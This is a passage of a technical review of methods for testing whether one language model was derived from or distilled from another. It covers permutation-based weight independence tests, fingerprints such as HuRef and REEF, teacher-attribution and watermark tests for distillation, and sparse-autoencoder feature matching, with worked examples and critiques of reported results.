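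Kim's argument about vocabulary is better, although it relies on a directional measure. Solar and GLM share about 80,000 tokens, which is 41% of Solar's vocabulary and 53% of GLM's smaller vocabulary of 151,365 tokens. The Jaccard overlap is about 30%. Kim said that models of the same family usually share more than 70%, and all three figures are below that, so the choice of measure doesn't change the conclusion. But a developer can replace the vocabulary of an existing model, so low overlap doesn't rule out that one model's weights came from the other.

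The two models have similar designs, and Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping the arrangement of experts (parts of a layer that process only some of the tokens) close to that of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. But Solar has 48 layers to GLM-4.5-Air's 46, and it uses experts in every layer, whereas GLM-4.5's first layers have none. Fine-tuning alone does not change the number of layers or which of them use experts. The logs and checkpoints are more direct evidence because they record the training, including the high initial error expected when training starts from random weights.

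Ko later claimed that Solar had used most of GLM's training code. Upstage replied that Zhipu had never published that code. Even if the claim were true, two models trained with the same code from separate random weights would not share ancestry.

### An exact test based on hidden units

A general test of whether one model's weights come from another's needs a null baseline that accounts for similarities in design, code and data. *Independence Tests for Language Models*, by a team at Stanford University, gets this baseline from the order of a neural network's hidden units, which is arbitrary.

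Each layer of a language model contains a small network called an MLP. In Llama models, which Meta developed, it turns an input x into

MLP(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux),

where G, U and D are weight matrices, σ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each entry of the resulting list, before D, is a hidden unit. Swapping two units means swapping their rows in G and U and their columns in D. The output stays exactly the same, so the order of the units has no effect on what the model does.

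The test uses this freedom to create alternative versions of model A:

1. Random initialisation has no preferred order, so every order of A's hidden units was equally likely at the start.
2. Common training algorithms apply the same rule to every unit. Reordering the units before training therefore produces the same trained model with its units reordered.
3. Every reordered version of the trained model was thus as likely to arise as the actual one.
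4. If model B is independent of A, the similarity between A and B is equally likely to take any rank among the similarities between B and the reordered versions.

The rank gives an exact p-value for any measure of similarity. The test requires no assumption about how B's developer trained B. Unlike a test that shuffles the inputs, it does not flag two models merely because they learned from similar data. The argument would fail if, for example, A's developer had set each unit's learning rate according to its position.

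Fine-tuning mostly preserves the order of a model's units, so unit 300 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 300 of its parent. Reordering the parent's units destroys this correspondence. A fine-tuned model should therefore be much more similar to its parent than to any reordered copy of the parent.

The test separated related from unrelated pairs when applied to the plain distance between weights, which earlier researchers had found unreliable for this purpose. Some related pairs are further apart than some unrelated ones. The Stanford team suggests that using each pair's own reordered versions as a baseline puts the distances on a common scale.

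### One-to-one matching

With 99 reordered versions, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01. That is too high for a survey of many models, since about one unrelated pair in a hundred would reach it by chance. More versions would lower this minimum but take more computation.

The team's faster method compares every hidden unit of A with every unit of B, using either their weights or their activity on a set of inputs. It then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity. The score is the Spearman rank correlation between the positions of the matched units,

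ρ = 1 − 6Σδᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and δᵢ is the difference in position between unit i and its partner. If five units match in order except that the third and fourth are swapped, the sum is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

This score depends only on the positions of the matched units, so the search for the best match does not inflate it, even though unrelated models also have some pairs of fairly similar units. If the models are independent, every matching is equally likely, so the distribution of ρ is known in advance and no reshuffling is necessary. The team converts ρ to a p-value with a t-distribution. This approximation is close for thousands of units but less accurate for the most extreme p-values. The team then combines the p-values from all layers with Fisher's method, a standard technique for independent p-values.

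The researchers tested 21 models with the same 7-billion-weight Llama design. According to public documentation, 69 of the 210 possible pairs share ancestry and 141 do not. For all 69 related pairs, matching by weights and matching by activity both gave p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, roughly the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic can represent at full precision. For the 141 unrelated pairs, p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. The related models included Llemma, a mathematics model trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2, or 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

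Output similarity was a poor guide to ancestry in the same collection. Code Llama derives from Llama 2, but its outputs were further from Llama 2's by Jensen–Shannon divergence than those of the original LLaMA and Amber, which both started from separate random weights.

As a harder check, the team trained two models with the same design on the same data, changing only the random initialisation and the order of the data. Four tests at each of four stages of training gave 16 p-values, of which one was below 0.05 (0.027), about what chance would produce. The method did confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, shares ancestry with Llama 2 70B.

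A small p-value does not show which model, if either, was derived from the other, because two models with a common ancestor give the same kind of result as a parent and its fine-tuned child. Even if the result for Solar and GLM had been positive, establishing which came from the other would have required other evidence, such as release dates or training records.

### Disguised and restructured copies

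Someone who wants to hide a copy can shuffle its hidden units, which defeats the exact test without changing the copy's outputs. The test also requires both models to have the same number of units. *Independence Tests for Language Models* therefore includes a second version that does not rely on the original order.

The method matches the two models' hidden units twice, first by their activity after multiplication by G and then by their activity after multiplication by U. Anyone who reorders the rows of G must reorder the rows of U the same way, or the MLP will multiply the wrong numbers together. If one model is a reordered copy of the other, both matchings should recover the same order. The score is the rank correlation between the two matchings.

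No theorem guarantees that the result is a valid p-value. In the exact test, independence makes every matching equally likely. The second version requires the two matchings to be unrelated whenever the models are independent, and training might prevent this. For example, a unit that is unusually active through G might also be unusually active through U in both models, which would make the matchings agree without any shared ancestry.

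The evidence for treating the result as a p-value is therefore empirical. Values for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, while every related pair had a value of about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less. However, the unrelated pairs come from only six base models, which can be paired in 15 ways. A sample this small could reveal frequent false alarms, but it cannot confirm that a value of 10⁻⁶⁰ would arise by chance only once in 10⁶⁰ comparisons.

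The second version can also locate copied parts. Meta reported that it had made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing some of its layers and units. The researchers compared all 32 layers of the larger model with all 28 of the smaller one and accepted matches with values below 0.0001. If the values behave as p-values, the 896 comparisons should produce about 0.09 false matches. Every layer of the smaller model had a match, in the right order, and the missing layers were 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model.

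For Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta also pruned from the 8B model, only 13 of 16 layers had a match. One unmatched layer in a model is therefore weak evidence that its developer trained the model from scratch.

For models with a different kind of MLP, such as GPT-2, the team first trains a Llama-style MLP to imitate each model's original MLP, then compares the imitations. GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it had a value of about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹. Three unrelated pairs had values between 0.36 and 0.77.

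### Fingerprints without an exact baseline

Other methods compute a fingerprint, a summary of a model that should survive fine-tuning. HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses products of weight matrices. One such product is

E W_Qᵀ W_K Eᵀ,

where E contains the input representation of each token, and W_Q and W_K belong to the attention step, which relates tokens to one another. The purpose of multiplying the matrices is to make simple disguises cancel. If someone rotates the representation, E changes, but the attention matrices must change in the opposite way to preserve the outputs, and the product stays the same.

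The Stanford researchers found a way to disguise a model's weights that does not cancel out in the HuRef products. It rotates the representation, replaces the LayerNorm weights with arbitrary non-zero numbers and adjusts the neighbouring matrices so that the outputs stay exactly the same. The researchers compared Llama 2 7B with disguised and undisguised models, using three HuRef products and their own second test.

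| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | HuRef cosine similarities | Second Stanford test |
|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned versions | 0.99 to 1.00 | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less |
| Three separately trained models | −0.01 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.94 |
| Rotated copies of Llama 2 and the fine-tuned versions | 0.03 to 0.16 | about 10⁻³⁰⁸ or less |

HuRef separates the two groups clearly when no disguise is applied, and the scores of separately trained models provide a sensible baseline. But HuRef gives no p-value, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate. With the disguise, even an exact copy of Llama 2 scores about the same as an unrelated model. The exact Stanford test also fails to detect these disguised copies, with p-values between 0.24 and 0.86.

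A copier could replace every LayerNorm weight without changing the model's outputs, so a centred LayerNorm correlation near zero cannot rule out that Solar is a deliberately disguised copy. Nothing in the reports suggests that Upstage did this, but a method meant to catch copying has to allow for it.

To undo the disguise, the researchers searched for the rotation that best aligned the two models' weights, but this search also found a good alignment between independent models. Choosing the best of many rotations can therefore make independent models appear to match, as can choosing the best of many layers.

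REEF, a fingerprint that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares representations instead of weights. It runs both models on the same texts and measures the similarity of their representations with CKA. The Stanford disguise should not prevent REEF from detecting a copy, because each layer's outputs are exact rotations of the original ones. CKA ignores rotation, so it equals 1 for each layer.

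A score below 1 is harder to interpret. It has to be compared with a baseline from separately trained models, and any error rate depends on how well those models represent the models under suspicion. A high score may also have a cause other than shared weights. In the bird-image experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, training on a teacher's logits gave students nearly the same representations.

Some methods work without access to the weights. A developer can plant a fingerprint before release by training a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, and later check whether a suspect model responds the same way. This does not work for models released without a fingerprint. Other methods compare two models' answers to chosen prompts, but *Independence Tests for Language Models* points out that these comparisons have weaker theoretical guarantees and do not provide exact p-values.

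### Why these tests do not detect distillation

Under the Stanford definition, a student that began from its own random weights is independent of its teacher. Reordering the teacher's hidden units does not change the teacher's outputs, so the student would have learned the same weights from any reordered version. The student's weights therefore contain no information about the teacher's order, and the exact test's p-values are as evenly spread as they would be for an unrelated model. A high p-value for Solar and GLM would not have ruled out training on GLM's outputs, because testing for that requires a different kind of evidence.

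The second Stanford test has no such guarantee, and one experiment shows that it can give very low values for weights trained only to imitate another model's outputs. The researchers took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and replaced its MLPs one at a time. Each new MLP was trained from random weights to reproduce the outputs of the one it replaced. When compared with the original Llama 2, 31 of the 32 replacements had values below 10⁻¹⁷⁰. The other, which reproduced the outputs poorly, had a value of about 10⁻²⁶.

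These MLPs inherited no weights, so a positive result for a single layer can mean that someone trained it to imitate the original layer. Unlike ordinary distillation, such training requires access to the original model's internals, so the experiment does not show whether the test would detect distillation.

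## Claims that one model was trained on another's outputs

In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that others were copying their models through distillation. Google described an attempt to clone Gemini with more than 100,000 prompts, and OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling American models. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies detect such copying mainly through usage records, such as the details of each request and links between internet addresses.

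Usage records can show that someone collected many of a model's outputs, but not which model, if any, was trained on them. Tying the requests to a company is also difficult, because collectors spread them over many accounts and resellers, as Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Watermark Basins*. Only the provider has the records, so outsiders cannot use them to check an accusation, but they can examine the suspect model itself, usually by comparing its outputs with those of possible teachers.

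### Why a ranking always has a winner

Ranking possible teachers by their similarity to a suspect model always puts one first, even if the true teacher isn't on the list or the suspect never had one. Part of the top candidate's lead may be due to chance, and testing more prompts reduces only that part. Suppose a suspect had no teacher and its true similarities to three candidates are 0.61, 0.60 and 0.58, with the first scoring highest because it writes in the plainest style. With enough prompts, the first candidate's lead would become statistically significant, but it would still be wrong to name that candidate as the teacher.

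*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-14B initially had a similarity of 0.64 with DeepSeek-R1 and 0.59 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ranking the two by similarity would have picked DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, but it cannot have been, because it came out after Qwen2.5-14B.

### Kimi-K2 and Claude

The same study's main result is that Kimi-K2 (thinking), from the Chinese company Moonshot, behaves more like Claude than any other model from outside Anthropic. Yang and colleagues compared 18 models from eight providers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking). "Thinking" versions write out their reasoning before they answer. The models acted as customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, and could call tools, such as a function that looks up an order.

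The first of the study's two scores, response pattern similarity, compares the agents' wording. A language model sorts each agent's messages into five stages: checking the customer's identity, asking for missing details, carrying out the task, seeking confirmation and reporting the result. It then rates how alike the two agents are at each stage on a scale of 1 to 5, and the score is the average rating.

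Stages that occur in only one of the two conversations do not count. An agent that always asks for confirmation before cancelling a booking and another that never asks could therefore get a perfect 5. Yang and colleagues excluded these stages to measure similarity rather than coverage, but a missing stage is a difference in behaviour. The judge is also told which agent is the reference and asked to look for signs that the other learned from it, which may raise the ratings.

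The second score, action graph similarity, covers the use of tools. It is the average of three sub-scores:

- **Optional tools:** the share of optional tools that both agents use or both skip. A tool is optional if some, but not all, of the successful models used it on that task.
- **Order:** the cosine similarity of three rates, which are how often the agent looks something up just after a change, how often it does so just before one, and how often it retries a tool after an error.
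- **Reuse:** the cosine similarity of three numbers, which are the share of calls that use an earlier result, the length of the longest chain of such calls, and the share of reused results that feed two or more later calls.

Leaving out the tools that every successful model used makes sense, because the task may require them. The table gives the scores of five models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking).

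| Model | Optional tools | Order | Reuse | Action graph similarity | Response pattern similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 81.0% | 74.4% | 93.7% | 83.0% | 3.85 |
| Kimi-K2 (thinking) | 82.6% | 70.8% | 94.7% | 82.7% | 3.65 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 71.9% | 88.7% | 80.3% | 3.42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.9% | 74.6% | 88.0% | 79.5% | 3.15 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 69.4% | 87.7% | 76.1% | 2.70 |

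Yang and colleagues emphasise that Kimi beat Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 on two sub-scores, optional tools and reuse. Kimi did not beat it on the average of the three sub-scores or on wording. Its leads of 1.6 and 1.0 points are small compared with the 5.3 points by which Kimi's action graph similarity moved in a separate test when the temperature was changed.

Of the 18 models, 16 had a reuse sub-score of at least 85%. As with LayerNorm weights, the cosine of lists without negative numbers tends to be high even when the lists are unrelated. For two random directions in three dimensions with no negative coordinates, each coordinate averages 1/2, so the average cosine is 3 × (1/2)² = 0.75.

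Real baselines for reuse can be higher still, because the length of a chain is a whole number while the other two features never exceed 1. Suppose that one agent reuses results in 40% of its calls, has a longest chain of 4 and never uses a result twice. A second agent's values for the same features are 80%, 2 and 50%. The cosine similarity between the two agents is 0.94, even though they differ on every feature.

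The study's baseline for related and unrelated models is three pairs scored on 50 tasks. Two pairs from the same developer had action graph similarities of 87.2% (Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5) and 86.7% (two DeepSeek models). The only pair from different developers, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had 81.1%, and one pair cannot show how much unrelated models vary. Kimi's 82.7% looks like an unrelated model's score by this baseline. On the full set of tasks, however, Opus 4.1 scored only 83.0% and DeepSeek-R1 78.6%, so Kimi's score is close to that of another Claude model.

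Nearly all the scores use Claude as the only reference, so they rank models by closeness to Claude and do not rank possible teachers of Kimi. Yang and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with GPT-5 as the reference. Kimi-K2 (thinking) was 5.8 points closer to Claude than to GPT-5, which they take as confirmation that it inherited Claude's behaviour. But all eight models in this check were closer to Claude, including DeepSeek-R1, which was closer by 7.7 points even though it came out before Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other six models from outside Anthropic were closer to Claude by 3.6 points on average, so only about 2 of Kimi's 5.8 points are specific to Kimi.

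Shared instructions can also make agents look alike. In a small test on 14 tasks, Yang and colleagues moved GPT-5 and Claude to a software framework with instructions to combine actions and use efficient tools. The two models' agreement on optional tools rose from 0.21 to 0.76. The main comparison avoids this problem by running every model in the same framework with few instructions.

### An experiment with a known teacher

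The best evidence for the action score comes from the experiment in which Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 200 conversations by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured its similarity to Claude and to DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the training. They also calculated graph edit similarity, an older measure based on how many changes would turn one agent's graph of tool calls into the other's.

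| Score | With Claude, before and after | Change | With DeepSeek-R1, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action graph similarity | 0.59 → 0.72 | +0.13 | 0.64 → 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Reuse sub-score | 0.73 → 0.99 | +0.27 | 0.71 → 0.87 | +0.16 |
| Graph edit similarity | 0.42 → 0.65 | +0.23 | 0.39 → 0.59 | +0.20 |
| Response pattern similarity | 2.03 → 3.39 | +1.36 | 2.00 → 2.81 | +0.81 |

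The student's action graph similarity rose only with its teacher, while its graph edit similarity rose almost equally with the teacher and the other model. Learning to complete the tasks makes an agent more like any competent agent, so a rise in similarity to one model is weak evidence that the agent was trained on that model's outputs unless it is compared with a model that wasn't the teacher. The reuse sub-score, one of the two on which Kimi beat Opus 4.1, also rose with both models. The experiment covered only one student and one teacher, and the student was trained on tasks from the benchmark itself.

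The student's final similarity to Claude, 0.72, is lower than GPT-5's 76.1% in the main comparison. The score's level therefore cannot distinguish students from other models, although a change in the score might. For Kimi, the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is between the ordinary Kimi-K2 and the thinking version. On 50 tasks, the ordinary version's similarity was 75.9% with Claude and 74.9% with GPT-5, compared with 81.9% and 76.1% for the thinking version. The rise of 6.0 points towards Claude and 1.2 towards GPT-5 is consistent with distillation from Claude, but it is weak evidence because the Claude reference was also a thinking version, and changing the temperature alone moved Kimi's score by almost as much.

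### Measuring the change from an earlier version

Rawat and colleagues built a detection method on this kind of comparison. The auditor needs an earlier version of the suspect, called the reference, that ideally never learned from any of the candidate teachers. Each candidate answers the same prompts. The auditor then runs the suspect S and the reference R on every answer and records ℓ, the average negative log-probability per token, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. A candidate's answer y to a prompt x gets the score

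f = ℓ_R(x, y) − ℓ_S(x, y).

For example, candidate A might write simple text, with an ℓ of 0.55 under the reference and 0.50 under the suspect. Candidate B's text might be harder to predict, with an ℓ of 1.10 under the reference and 0.80 under the suspect. Raw likelihood, which uses only the suspect, favours A because 0.50 is lower than 0.80. The reference-based score favours B because ℓ falls by 0.30 from the reference to the suspect on B's text, but by only 0.05 on A's.

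To test the method, the researchers distilled small models from three teachers, using two sets of mathematics and reasoning prompts, and kept the 19 students that had improved. They then used the method to predict which of four candidates had taught each student, using prompts from the set that the student had not trained on. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for each teacher.

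| Method | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Raw likelihood | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Symmetric coverage | 86 | 33 | 0 |
| Symmetric coverage with a reference | 75 | 83 | 17 |
| Likelihood with a reference | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A directional score with a baseline clearly beat symmetric coverage, which is based on the wording of the answers. Direction alone did not help. Raw likelihood is equally directional, but it did worst, and worse than guessing, because it gives high scores to text that is easy for any model to predict, whichever model taught the suspect. Adding a reference also improved symmetric coverage for two of the three teachers.

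Each figure is the better result from two rules for picking the winner, which slightly inflates the results for every method. This hardly affects the reference-based likelihood, which won at least 99.9% of the comparisons between individual scores. In one series of tests, the method identified the right teacher after a student had trained on only 32 examples.

The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for each of seven public models whose developers say they trained on its outputs. When given only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method was wrong every time. This is a serious limitation, because many commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning or none at all.

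The reference has to be close to the suspect in other ways too. Some students were built on an instruction-tuned Llama model (one trained to follow instructions) and taught by GPT-OSS-120B. For these students, replacing the reference with a version that lacked this tuning cut accuracy from 100% to 0%, because the score then included the effects of instruction tuning as well as those of the teacher. Unusual instructions to the teacher can also hide the signal. When four students learned from answers in a highly customised format, the method identified the teacher of only two. Adding examples of the student's own answers to the candidates' prompts increased the number identified to three.

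### Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher

The highest reference-based score still belongs to someone when the true teacher is absent. Rawat and colleagues therefore use the margin between the top candidate and the runner-up,

δ = average score of the top candidate − average score of the runner-up.

A true teacher should stand out, while candidates that did not teach the suspect should have similar scores. The procedure has four steps:

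1. Choose a threshold τ from models whose teachers are known.
2. Test whether δ is significantly greater than τ. Testing against zero would be too lenient, because with about 200 prompts even a negligible margin can be significant.
3. Multiply the p-value by K − 1, where K is the number of candidates, to correct for choosing the top candidate after seeing the scores. With ten candidates, a p-value of 0.004 becomes 0.036 and one of 0.006 becomes 0.054.
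4. Repeat the test on a second set of prompts. Both corrected p-values must be below 0.05, and both sets must have the same winner.

The procedure detected 13 of the 19 distilled students when its thresholds were based on other students of the same teachers. These included all 12 students of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B but only one of the seven taught by Llama, whose answers contain no separate reasoning and left a much fainter signal. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list of candidates, the procedure never identified another model as the teacher.

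The procedure did worse when the threshold was set using only students of other teachers, wrongly identifying a substitute as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases (26%). This figure is more relevant to an auditor who has no known students of the suspected teacher. The first test produced no false accusations, but with only 19 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 15%. Every case in both tests involved a distilled student whose true teacher was missing from the list, so the results do not show how often the procedure would identify a teacher for a model that never had one.

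The procedure detected six of the seven public students of DeepSeek-R1 and produced no false accusations when R1 was removed. It missed s1.1-32B because it requires both prompt sets to agree. R1 ranked first on both sets, and the corrected p-value on one was 8.5 × 10⁻³⁴, but the margin on the other was below the threshold.

Rawat and colleagues also applied the reference-based scores to models with undisclosed training. DeepSeek-R1 was the clear leading candidate for the teacher of QwQ-32B, a Chinese reasoning model. The release dates are consistent with this, since R1 came out after the preview version of QwQ-32B, which served as the reference, and before the final version. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models had no suitable earlier version, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, a much older model, as the reference. The top candidates for their teacher were DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview.

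All of these models may have learned from OpenAI's o1, so this does not mean that OpenAI distilled a Chinese model. o1 ranked low as a candidate because its full reasoning is hidden. A relative of the true teacher can therefore rank first even when the teacher itself is on the list. Rawat and colleagues call these results preliminary. OpenAI employs one of the researchers and helped fund the work, which is relevant when the suspected teacher is an OpenAI model.

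### Comparing a suspect with models of known origin

A test of one particular teacher avoids the problem of choosing from a list. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, compare the suspect with shadow models, which the auditor trains to find out what distilled and independent models look like. They trained 50 shadow models on a teacher's reasoning and 50 on reference answers to the same questions. For each question i, they measured how well every model predicts the teacher's reasoning, and fitted one normal distribution to the distilled models and another to the independent ones. If gᵢ is the suspect's result, the evidence from that question is

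λᵢ = ln( p(gᵢ | distilled) / p(gᵢ | independent) ).

A single question says little. A distilled model had a higher value than an independent one only about 67% of the time. Adding up λᵢ over 500 questions separated the two groups completely. The p-value comes from the suspect's rank among the independent shadow models:

p = (1 + number of independent shadow models with a total at least as high) / 51.

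The lowest possible value is therefore about 0.02. At that level, the test flagged every suspect model that had been distilled, and its estimated false-positive rate was about 2%.

These error rates hold only under strong assumptions. The test questions must come from the suspect's training data, so in practice the provider must already have found the relevant requests in its logs. The suspect must also have been trained with the same procedure as the shadow models. The independent models learned from reference answers, not from another teacher's reasoning, so the error rates don't cover suspects trained on a different reasoning model's outputs. Such a suspect might also predict this teacher's reasoning unusually well, and the test could then wrongly identify this teacher as the source.

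### Watermarks and decoy keys

A provider can also watermark its model's outputs so that it can later test whether another model was trained on them. The watermark uses a secret key to influence the random choice of each token, and a model that trains on enough of this text picks up a faint trace of the key. Chang and colleagues, at Meta, look for this trace in the suspect model's text. They calculate how the weights of a separate small model would have to change to make that text more likely. They do the same for text that the provider's model writes with the claimed key and with each of 999 decoy keys, then rank the keys by the cosine similarity between each key's weight change and the suspect's.

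The p-value is based on rank, as in a permutation test, and equals the claimed key's rank divided by 1,000. Raw cosines are unreliable because solving mathematics problems in a similar format pushes the probe in similar directions regardless of the key. Chang and colleagues therefore first remove 100 directions that account for most of the variation among 43 unrelated models, much as centring removed the shared mean from the LayerNorm weights.

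They tested 1,200 student models with 24 different designs, all taught mathematics by one watermarked model. At a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%, the method detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. An earlier method, which counts the tokens favoured by the watermark, detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases.

The nominal rate is an average over randomly drawn keys, but a provider bases its accusations on one particular key. Across the 1,000 keys, the median false-positive rate was 4.3% at a nominal 5%, while the worst key flagged 23 to 26% of the unrelated cases. Some of that is a best-match effect, since with so few cases, the worst of 1,000 keys could reach about 13.5% by chance even if every key had a true rate of 5%. A provider can reduce the risk of a false accusation by first checking its own key on many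 unrelated models.

The test works only if the teacher had a watermark when the developer collected its outputs. Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026, so the test cannot determine whether Kimi-K2, a 2025 model, learned from Claude. The test prompts also have to match the subject of the distillation. With the one-token watermark and a nominal rate of 1%, the test detected all of the students trained on mathematics when the prompts were similar problems, but only 5% of them on programming prompts and 1% on general chat.

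Quantizing the weights to 8 bits and further reinforcement learning had little effect on detection. Further fine-tuning on other reasoning text reduced the detection rate to 1 or 2%, about the rate expected by chance, even though a test with access to the weights could still find the watermark. With a three-token watermark, detection was also at chance when no more than 10% of the training examples came from the watermarked teacher. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a model was not trained on the teacher's outputs. A positive result is much more specific evidence of such training than general similarity is, but it does not show how the developer got the text, which someone else may have collected and published.

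### How reliably distillation leaves a resemblance

All of these methods assume that a student resembles its teacher more than other models do. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) tested this assumption with 4,189 small image, sound and text models. Each student learned from a mixture of the correct answers and the teacher's output probabilities. One control had the same design and initial weights as the student but learned only from the correct answers. Another learned from a mixture of the correct answers and equal probabilities for every answer, instead of the teacher's probabilities.

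The table gives the share of test inputs on which each model's top prediction differed from the teacher's. The students shown are those that relied most on the teacher, and the controls learned only from the correct answers.

| Setting | Control | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, student and teacher of the same design | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| Same, with randomly altered training images | 19.6% | 13.6% |
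| Image classifier, smaller student | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Text model, student and teacher of the same design | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| Text model, smaller student | 25.2% | 21.4% |

Distillation made the student clearly resemble the teacher in some settings and hardly at all in others. For the smaller image student, one control that learned from equal probabilities came slightly closer to the teacher (49.3%) than the student did. This is probably because the teacher had learned its training images almost perfectly. Its outputs on them were close to the correct answers, so they gave the student little that the control could not learn without a teacher.

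Where students resembled their teachers, they copied mistakes more than correct answers. In the text models of the same design, distillation raised agreement with the teacher by up to 10 points on inputs where the teacher was wrong, but only by about 2 where it was right. Some of this difference may arise because the controls already agree with the teacher on most of its correct answers, leaving less room for an increase. Either way, shared errors are better evidence of distillation than shared correct answers.

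These findings seem to conflict with those of Rawat and colleagues, who could identify a teacher after 32 examples, but differences between the experiments probably explain this. Mason-Williams and colleagues used students and controls that learned from the same data as the teacher, so even the controls resembled it closely. Rawat and colleagues trained existing language models on long answers by a teacher with its own style, and measured the change from before training. Mason-Williams and colleagues' small models are also a poor guide to how closely large language models come to resemble their teachers. They do show that a student may resemble its teacher no more than an independently trained model does, so a low similarity score doesn't rule out that one model was trained on another's outputs.

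## Comparing internal features before and after fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model usually has a known parent, so the question is what the extra training changed. Model diffing often sorts features into those that both models have and those that only one has. The share of features in common is then a similarity score, which depends on how researchers find and match the features.

### Four ways to match features

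A single number in a representation rarely stands for one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_F d_F.

Here h is the representation, b is a constant and F is the size of the dictionary, often tens of thousands of features. The z values, called activations, are nearly all zero for any given text. Each d is a feature's decoder vector, the direction the feature adds to the representation. Each feature also has an encoder vector, which determines when the feature is active.

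To compare two models, researchers can train an SAE on each and measure the cosine similarity between decoder vectors. They usually count a pair as a match if the cosine is at least 0.7. The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so they also need a rule for deciding which features to compare:

- One-way nearest match gives each feature of model A its most similar feature in model B. Several features of A can have the same partner.
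- Mutual nearest match keeps a pair only if each feature is the other's nearest.
- Greedy pairing takes the most similar pair, removes both features and repeats.
- Optimal one-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity.

Suppose A and B have ten features each. Five of A's features have a cosine of about 0.8 with one feature of B, the other five have a cosine of about 0.8 with a second, and all remaining cosines between the two models' features are near zero.

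| Rule | Matches |
|---|---|
| One-way, from A to B | 10 of 10 |
| One-way, from B to A | 2 of 10 |
| Mutual nearest | 2 of 10 |
| Greedy | 2 of 10 |
| Hungarian | 2 of 10 |

The one-way rate from A to B is 100%, although eight of B's features have no counterpart in A. A's ten features are more than two features repeated. Five directions that each have a cosine of 0.8 with the same vector can have cosines of only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other, which is below the 0.7 threshold, so they would count as five different features. The Hungarian algorithm pairs all ten features of A, but eight of the pairs fall below the threshold.

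Greedy pairing can miss matches that the Hungarian algorithm finds. Suppose a₁ has cosines of 0.90 with b₁ and 0.85 with b₂, while a₂ has cosines of 0.80 with b₁ and 0.30 with b₂. Greedy pairing puts a₁ with b₁ first, which leaves a₂ with b₂, a poor match. The Hungarian algorithm pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, which gives two good matches and a total similarity of 1.65 instead of 1.20.

### How much the rule matters

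For sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of equal size trained on the same model, the choice between one-to-one and one-way matching hardly matters. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The SAEs differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. A feature counted as shared if Hungarian matching, which is one-to-one, gave it the same partner using encoder vectors as using decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. 42% of features were shared, and one-way matching gave essentially the same percentage. The one-way cosine was higher for some features but identical for the vast majority.

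Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found the same for GPT-2, where the sets of features matched by the one-way and Hungarian rules had a Jaccard overlap of 0.978. One-way matching needs much less computation, and later work such as *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses it to decide which features are stable. This is reasonable for similar dictionaries, in which few features share the same best match, but the worked example shows that the rule itself does not prevent such sharing.

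The gap can be larger when researchers use the matches for further analysis. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) transfers attribution graphs, which record how features influence each other, from one seed's dictionary to another's. By the study's measure, nearest matching reproduced 0.246 of the reference graph and one-to-one matching reproduced 0.221. One-to-one matching can also score higher. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared Gemma-2-2B with the larger Gemma-2-9B. Their similarity score, a form of canonical correlation, peaked at 0.73 with one-to-one pairs and 0.69 when features could share a partner. One-way matching never lowers the similarity of individual pairs, but it can lower scores that researchers then compute from those pairs.

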